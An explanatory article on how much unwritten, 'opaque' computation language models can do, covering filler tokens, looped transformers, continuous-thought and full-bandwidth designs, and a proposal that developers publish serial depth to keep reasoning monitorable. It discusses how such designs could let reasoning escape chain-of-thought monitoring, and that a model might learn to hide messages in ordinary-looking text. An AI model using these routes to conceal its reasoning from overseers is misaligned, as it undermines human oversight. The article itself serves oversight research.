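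A horizon of three minutes means that the model solves about half of the problems that take people three minutes, not that the model thinks for three minutes. The horizon doesn't measure depth either, since a problem may take people a long time because it involves many separate calculations that a network can do in parallel.

For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the horizon was 3.0 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.84 to 62 minutes. The interval is so wide that it is hard to say whether the true horizon is closer to one minute or one hour.

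Researchers later gave the same kinds of problem to GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model. The table shows how often each model was right on some of these kinds. The last column gives Astra's horizon for each kind separately, where its results allowed an estimate.

| Problems | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups with up to ten links | 63% | 100% | – |
| School mathematics | 84% | 97% | – |
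| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 24 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-2 (finding the rule behind patterns in grids) | 1% | 55% | 6 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
| Logic puzzles | 3% | 35% | 1.6 minutes |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
| KenKen (number grids with arithmetic clues) | 3% | 15% | 15 seconds |

The gains are large, especially in lookups and competition mathematics. Astra's perfect scores on ten-link lookups show that it can combine many links in one pass. It may not follow them one at a time, since the doubling method needs only five layers for ten links if the prompt contains them all.

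The researchers couldn't fit a sensible curve to Astra's results because it got at least 98 per cent right on ten of the benchmarks but did badly on some others, even with short problems. The fitted curve was therefore nearly flat. It predicted 80 per cent success on problems that take a person one minute and 50 per cent on those that take two and a half hours. Since the curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, it would predict 20 per cent success on problems that take a person 375 hours, which nobody has tested.

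To get a more plausible estimate, the researchers added ten invented benchmarks with problems that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would get them all wrong. This reduced the horizon from 150 minutes to about 19. Leaving out the benchmarks that Astra had nearly mastered gave 9 minutes instead, though this probably underestimates its ability. Their overall guess was 15 to 40 minutes.

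One commenter objected that the researchers had no good reason to assume a score of zero. Going by the existing results, Astra might solve at least half of the problems that take two to four hours, in which case the invented benchmarks would lower the estimate without any evidence. The researchers replied that Astra already does badly on some much shorter problems, such as sudoku and KenKen, so there must be long ones that it can't do at all. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how many such benchmarks to add. The middle estimate is over an hour with one invented benchmark and can be as low as 13 minutes with twenty.

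The commenter preferred to conclude that Astra has no well-defined horizon, and that if it had one, it would probably be above 8 minutes. The table supports the first claim. Astra's horizon for competition mathematics is nearly a hundred times its horizon for KenKen, so the overall figure depends heavily on which problems the researchers included.

There is also no standard way to get a model's best performance without a chain of thought. Sheffield and colleagues note that a model may perform below its ability when it has to answer at once, but training it to answer this way may give it new abilities. Researchers also disagree about whether Astra's design gives it more depth than earlier models, so we can't yet tell from the gains how much depth contributes.

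### Meaningless tokens

A model can sometimes do better if the prompt contains extra, uninformative text. In one test of Astra, researchers appended the numbers from 1 to 10, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 to each question. They confirmed that Astra produced no hidden reasoning in any of about 71,000 answers. Astra scored 77.1 per cent on competition mathematics without the numbers.

| Counted up to | Gain in percentage points | 95 per cent interval |
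|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.3 to 3.9 |
| 50 | 6.5 | 4.5 to 8.6 |
| 100 | 9.5 | 7.5 to 11.5 |
| 500 | 12.4 | 10.0 to 14.6 |
| 1,000 | 11.6 | 9.4 to 13.9 |

The gain levels off at about 500. On difficult science questions, the same numbers added at most about four points, and on one test of strategy, Astra did worse with them. It couldn't improve on the lookups because it already got them all right.

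These filler tokens let the model do more computation in parallel, because every layer runs its attention and feedforward parts at each token's position. If a problem has 500 cases to check, the model could in principle check a different one at each position, then use attention to collect the results. Nobody has shown that Astra does this, and the fillers might help for some other reason.

Filler tokens don't give the model a new set of consecutive steps, as a chain of thought does. If the filler is counting, 38 follows 37 whatever the model has computed, so the number can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first. Information still goes through each layer at most once before the answer. By Sheffield and colleagues' formula, doubling a text from 500 to 1,000 tokens adds one step per layer, because there are more contributions to add up. In the 80-layer model, this raises the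 depth from 6,240 to 6,320. Filler tokens should therefore help little with iterated squaring, where each result depends on the one before.

They also show a limit of counting every token as a readable point. We can read the numbers from 1 to 500, but we can't learn from them what the model computed at those positions.

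## What changes when a model loops its computation?

Filler tokens add parallel computation to a forward pass, but no consecutive steps. Developers can give a model more consecutive steps, without adding layers or text, by sending activations back to layers that have already run. Researchers did this by hand in back-patching, and several newer designs build the return path into the model. These designs differ in where the path leads, and so in how many layers a calculation can go through before people can read any of it. The table gives examples for a model with 80 layers.

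| Design | What goes back to the first layer | Longest path that avoids written tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | The chosen token | 80 layers |
| Looped transformer, four loops | Activations at the same position | 320 layers |
| Continuous thoughts, six in a row | The last layer's activations, in place of a token | 560 layers |
| Full-bandwidth transformer, 1,000 tokens | The last layer's activations, along with the token | 80,000 layers |

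### Repeating layers for the same token

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped transformer called Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters and only eight layers. The first two layers turn the text into activations e. The next four form a block that runs repeatedly, and the last two turn its final result into token probabilities. At each position, the block starts from a state s₀ of random numbers and repeats the calculation

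sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁).

With r loops, activations go through 2 + 4r + 2 layers. For 32 loops that is 132 layers, more than the 126 in Llama 3.1 405B, which has over a hundred times as many parameters. Every loop receives e again, just as every step of gradient descent needs the training data as well as the current weights.

During training, the number of loops varied randomly around an average of 32, and backpropagation covered only the last eight. The first two attempts failed. In one, the state became nearly identical for every token. In the other, the block learned to ignore the state it received, so 32 loops predicted text no better than one, which shows that a network can run many steps without making use of them.

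The successful attempt gave the following scores on multiple-choice tests, where guessing would get 25 per cent.

| Loops | Layers run | SciQ | ARC-Easy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 47.1% | 34.9% | 23.6% |
| 4 | 20 | 84.8% | 57.2% | 23.3% |
| 8 | 36 | 91.5% | 66.1% | 24.9% |
| 16 | 68 | 93.6% | 68.4% | 29.2% |
| 32 | 132 | 93.5% | 69.9% | 31.4% |

Huginn's score on SciQ, which mostly tests recall of scientific facts, stopped rising after 16 loops, while its MMLU score was still rising at 32. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, with written reasoning, it solved none with one loop and 42 per cent with 32.

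These figures exaggerate the benefit of looping, because a model trained with about 32 loops hasn't been prepared to answer after one. Geiping and colleagues therefore also trained the same layers without repetition. After 180 billion tokens, this network solved 2 per cent of the GSM8K problems and scored 73 per cent on SciQ, while Huginn solved 10 per cent and scored 81 per cent. Huginn did far more computation, so the comparison shows what loops add for a given number of parameters, not for a given amount of computation.

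The useful number of loops also depends on the prompt. On a harder set of science questions, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no worked examples, after about 20 loops with one example, and after 32 loops with 25 or more examples. Huginn can also stop looping once another loop barely changes its prediction. With this rule, it ran 3.5 more loops on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics, so the number of loops doesn't simply follow how difficult people would find the questions.

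### Are loops better than extra layers?

A block of four layers that runs twelve times performs as many consecutive steps as 48 separate layers, with a twelfth of the weights. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) compared such pairs of models. A simple formula described how accuracy rose with loops and with layers. On basic reasoning tasks, loops had 1.19 times the effect of layers.

One possible reason is that reasoning often needs the same operation twice. Suppose again that only layers 5 to 12 can retrieve the name of Lennon's spouse. An ordinary network that identifies Lennon at layer 14 would need a second copy of that fact in its later layers, but a network that repeats its whole stack runs layers 5 to 12 again in the next loop and can retrieve the name then.

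Results from Ouro, a family of models that run their whole stack of layers four times, fit this explanation. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter with or without looping, but that looping greatly improved performance on tasks that required combining facts. On most benchmarks, Ouro models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion.

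Ouro can stop early too, using a small gate that gives a probability of stopping after each loop. If the gate gives 0.2 after the first loop and 0.5 after the second, the total probability of having stopped is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the model would stop after two loops. Ordinary training tends to push the gate towards using every loop, because later loops predict better, receive more of the training and so improve further. Zhu and colleagues counteracted this by adding a term to the training objective that rewards a spread of stopping points.

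The case for loops is weaker when we compare models by computation instead of parameters. Running a stack four times takes about four times as much computation in training, enough to train a larger ordinary model instead. *Closing the Loop* (2026) trained both kinds on the same data, and the looped model beat an ordinary one with the same number of parameters on all 12 benchmarks. But an ordinary model with 2.7 times as many parameters, which took the same amount of computation to run, did as well or better and needed fewer resources to train.

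Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, accept that looped models should be compared this way. They estimate that Ouro's larger model should be compared with an ordinary model of 10.4 billion parameters, and Huginn with one of 112 billion. The figure for Huginn seems too high. Only 1.5 billion of its parameters are in the repeated block, and Geiping and colleagues estimate that training it took about as much compute as training a 32-billion-parameter model.

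Loopie-20B-A2B has 20 billion parameters, uses 2 billion for each token, and runs each of its 27 layers twice. Its developers compared it with their reproduction of a 48-layer model with 30 billion parameters. Loopie moved ahead after about 600 billion tokens of training and stayed ahead until the comparison ended at 800 billion.

The comparison held training time equal, not the number of operations. By a rough count, Loopie did 42 per cent more work per token, but it stored fewer layers, which saved memory, allowed larger batches and made the hardware more efficient. Its advantage therefore depends partly on how well the chips and software used run each design, though Gao and colleagues report efficiency gains on several kinds of chip.

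Loopie also repeats its layers in a different order. Ouro would run three layers in the order 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, while Loopie would run them in the order 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. A smaller Loopie model scored better with the second order once it had trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens. Both orders have the same depth, but only the first lets an early layer use a result from a later one. If layer 14 of Loopie identified a person, layers 5 to 12 still couldn't use that result, because they would already have finished running.

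### How many loops help?

The models differ widely in how many loops they use.

| Model | Stored layers | Loops | Layers run per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 8 | 32 | 132 |
| Ouro-1.4B | 24 | 4 | 96 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Loopie-20B-A2B | 27 | 2 | 54 |

The layer counts for Ouro come from *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026). Huginn needs many loops partly because its repeated block is small. Ouro gains little from running more than the four loops it was built for. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026), it solved about as many problems with six or eight loops as with four on most tasks.

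*How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) found that prediction kept improving up to 16 loops with the number of parameters fixed. Gao and colleagues chose two loops because the second gave the largest gain relative to the computation it added. These findings are compatible because the first doesn't account for the extra training computation.

Loops also make a model slower and more expensive to run. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that each loop adds a pass through the repeated layers, and that software normally stores separate keys and values for every loop. Huginn could avoid most of this storage by overwriting the keys and values every four loops, without doing worse on a test of conversation.

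### Replacing written steps with activations

A looped transformer still has to produce a token after a fixed number of loops, or when its gate stops it. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, a method that removes tokens from part of the reasoning by using the last layer's activations directly as the next input. After a set number of these inputs, called continuous thoughts, the model returns to ordinary text. With n thoughts, a calculation can go through n + 1 passes before the model produces a readable token. A written chain of the same length allows as many passes, but produces a readable token after each one.

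GPT-2 learned this gradually. It first trained on problems with written solutions. Then one or two thoughts replaced the first written step, then the second, and so on until no written steps remained. Without the gradual replacement, the model did no better than one trained to answer immediately.

They tested the method on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a set of puzzles about invented categories. A ProsQA prompt contains many statements such as "Every yumpus is a rempus", and the model has to find a chain of them that connects a character to the right category.

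| Training method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Continuous thoughts | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Gradual removal of steps, nothing in their place | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Gradual removal, filler tokens in their place | 24.1% | 96.6% |

Hao and colleagues say the model succeeds on ProsQA because a thought can keep several options open, whereas a written step commits the model to one. In one puzzle, the model gave the highest probability after the first thought, 0.33, to a category called "lempus". After the second thought, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which can be reached from another of the first-step options but not from "lempus".

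The last two rows of the table weaken this argument. On ProsQA, models given the same gradual training without continuous thoughts did almost as well, so most of the improvement must come from the training. On GSM8K, continuous thoughts clearly helped, though written reasoning still worked better, using about three times as many tokens. Training with continuous thoughts is slow because each thought needs the result of the previous pass, so the passes can't run in parallel.

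### Passing on activations along with the text

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, keep the written tokens and add a second channel beside them. After each pass, their model combines the last layer's activations h with the vector e for the chosen token, and uses the result as the next input:

input = (Wₕ h) × σ(Wₑ e).

Here Wₕ and Wₑ are learned matrices, σ is the sigmoid, and the multiplication is entry by entry. So the token determines how much of each entry gets through.

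In this design, a result from a late layer can return to the first layer without being converted to a token. Wang and colleagues point out that the longest path through T tokens of an L-layer model has T × L layers with or without this change. In an ordinary model, that path must pass through a single token after every L layers. The new design removes this requirement, so opaque serial depth grows from about L layers to about T × L.

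Training such a model one token at a time would be far too slow. Wang and colleagues instead run the model over a whole text in parallel, shift the resulting activations one position to the right, and run it again with these as part of the input. Three quarters of training used one pass, 22 per cent used two, and 3 per cent used three, an average of 1.28 passes. Without the three-pass share, the model became unstable when activations were fed back more times than in training.

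The models in the table have one billion parameters and were trained on 400 billion tokens, then trained further to follow instructions. HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 68.4% | 46.4% | 44.9% | 40.3% |
| Full-bandwidth, channel off | 67.9% | 46.0% | 46.5% | 40.5% |
| Full-bandwidth, channel on | 71.0% | 45.4% | 47.2% | 40.6% |
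| Channel on, second pass over the prompt | 71.8% | 48.4% | 47.6% | 41.7% |

Switching on the channel raised the GSM8K score by three points and changed the other scores by less than one point. It added less than 1 per cent to the compute needed to generate each token. A second pass over the prompt raised the score on every test but doubled the compute needed to process the prompt.

Another of their experiments suggests that the model hardly uses the depth this channel allows. They took four solutions, averaging 420 tokens, and tried to reconstruct the model's stored activations from the text alone. Three parallel passes reproduced them to within about 1.2 per cent and gave the same most likely next token in 99.88 per cent of cases. Activations can go round the channel only twice in three passes, compared with hundreds of times when the model wrote the solutions. Long chains of unwritten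 computation therefore seem to have contributed little to these solutions. A larger model, or one trained more to reason through the channel, might use it differently.

### Revising a whole passage at once

DiffusionGemma, a language model from Google DeepMind, loops over a block of text instead of a single token. It starts with 256 random tokens and revises them all in up to 48 steps, keeping tokens it predicts with confidence and replacing uncertain ones with new random tokens. Each step also passes the next step a vector for every position, which is the average of the vectors for possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

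*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates upper bounds on the opaque serial depth of DiffusionGemma and of the matching ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B A4B.

| Model | Depth, at most |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the state between steps is readable | 23,571 |
| DiffusionGemma, if it is not | 608,016 |

DiffusionGemma's bound is thus 1.1 times the ordinary model's if people can read what passes between the steps, and 28.6 times if they can't. The larger figure assumes the model runs all 48 steps. It usually stops after 12 to 16, which would lower the ratio to about ten.

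To find out how much the mixtures matter, Engels and colleagues reduced each one to its eight most likely tokens, or to those with a probability above 3 per cent. Benchmark scores stayed the same either way. Most of the tokens above the threshold were guesses at the final text, in that they matched the token that eventually appeared at or near that position, or had a similar meaning. The eight most likely tokens included many that made no sense, because late in the process the model often assigns nearly all the probability to one token and the other seven are arbitrary.

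This is good evidence that little unreadable information passes between the steps. But it comes from the model's developer, and Engels and colleagues warn that it may not apply to other designs, since DiffusionGemma builds its mixtures from token vectors. Readable snapshots also don't explain how the model gets from one to the next, because at each step any token can influence any other, including those before it. Under the rule of Sheffield and colleagues, which doesn't count such mixtures as readable, the model would get the high figure.

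### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, the technique behind Huginn and Ouro. OpenAI's chief scientist responded to concerns about the design by saying that the computation graphs of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth (quoted in Sheffield et al.).

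The report and the statement can both be true. If GPT-4 had 60 layers, for example, a model that runs 60 layers twice would be within the limit. But OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's depth, so the limit is unknown. The quoted statement also doesn't specify whether the computation graph covers one token or a whole answer. If it covers one token, even a full-bandwidth transformer would meet the limit, since its extra path runs from one token to the next. It would be surprising to leave such a path out of a reply to concerns about hidden reasoning, but a published design would resolve the question.

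Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris worry that developers could scale up the number of loops. More loops need no new parameters, so depth could rise much faster than it has with ordinary layers. The results from Ouro and Loopie suggest that adding many loops wouldn't be easy, because extra loops help little unless the model has been trained to use them, and each one increases the compute needed for training. Huginn shows that a model can learn to use dozens of loops, though only with a very small block.

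Sebastian Raschka regards looping as equivalent to having more layers. This is right for counting consecutive steps, and it implies that 60 layers run twice should worry us about as much as 120 separate layers. But the two designs can do different things with those steps, because a looped model can reuse stored facts while an ordinary model can store more of them.

Geoffrey Irving questions how low a bound on depth has to be before it means anything. The answer depends on the problem. Doubling the depth allows about twice as many steps of repeated squaring, but it roughly squares the number of links a model can follow in a chain of lookups in a prompt, because each extra layer can double the distance. Nobody has identified a depth below which a model can't do any reasoning that people would want to see.

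OpenAI reports that written reasoning is less useful for monitoring in Astra than in its earlier models. The cause is not established, and Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang found no evidence that looped models in general do worse than comparable ordinary ones.

### Should developers publish serial depth?

Sheffield and colleagues propose that AI developers track and report the opaque serial depth of their models. A developer can calculate it from a planned design before training starts, when the design is still easy to change, whereas measuring how well people can monitor a model requires a finished model and a choice of tests. A published figure for Astra would also be more informative than a ratio to an unpublished figure.

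Coconut and the full-bandwidth transformer would stand out by their measure, because both pass on activations that never had a meaning in human text. A looped transformer's tokens still count as readable, but each loop increases the depth of the computation between them.

They also want developers to disclose when they train one model on the outputs of another that has high depth. The second model might pick up abilities it couldn't have learned by itself, such as hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, and its own low depth figure would not show this.

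Sheffield and colleagues call their measure an imperfect proxy and hope that someone will develop a better one. They intend it to complement direct tests of monitoring and of what models can do without writing. They also concede that new designs may require human judgement about what counts as readable. The most serious weakness is that the measure ignores how later training changes a model's writing, so two models with the same published depth could differ greatly in how much of their reasoning people can follow.
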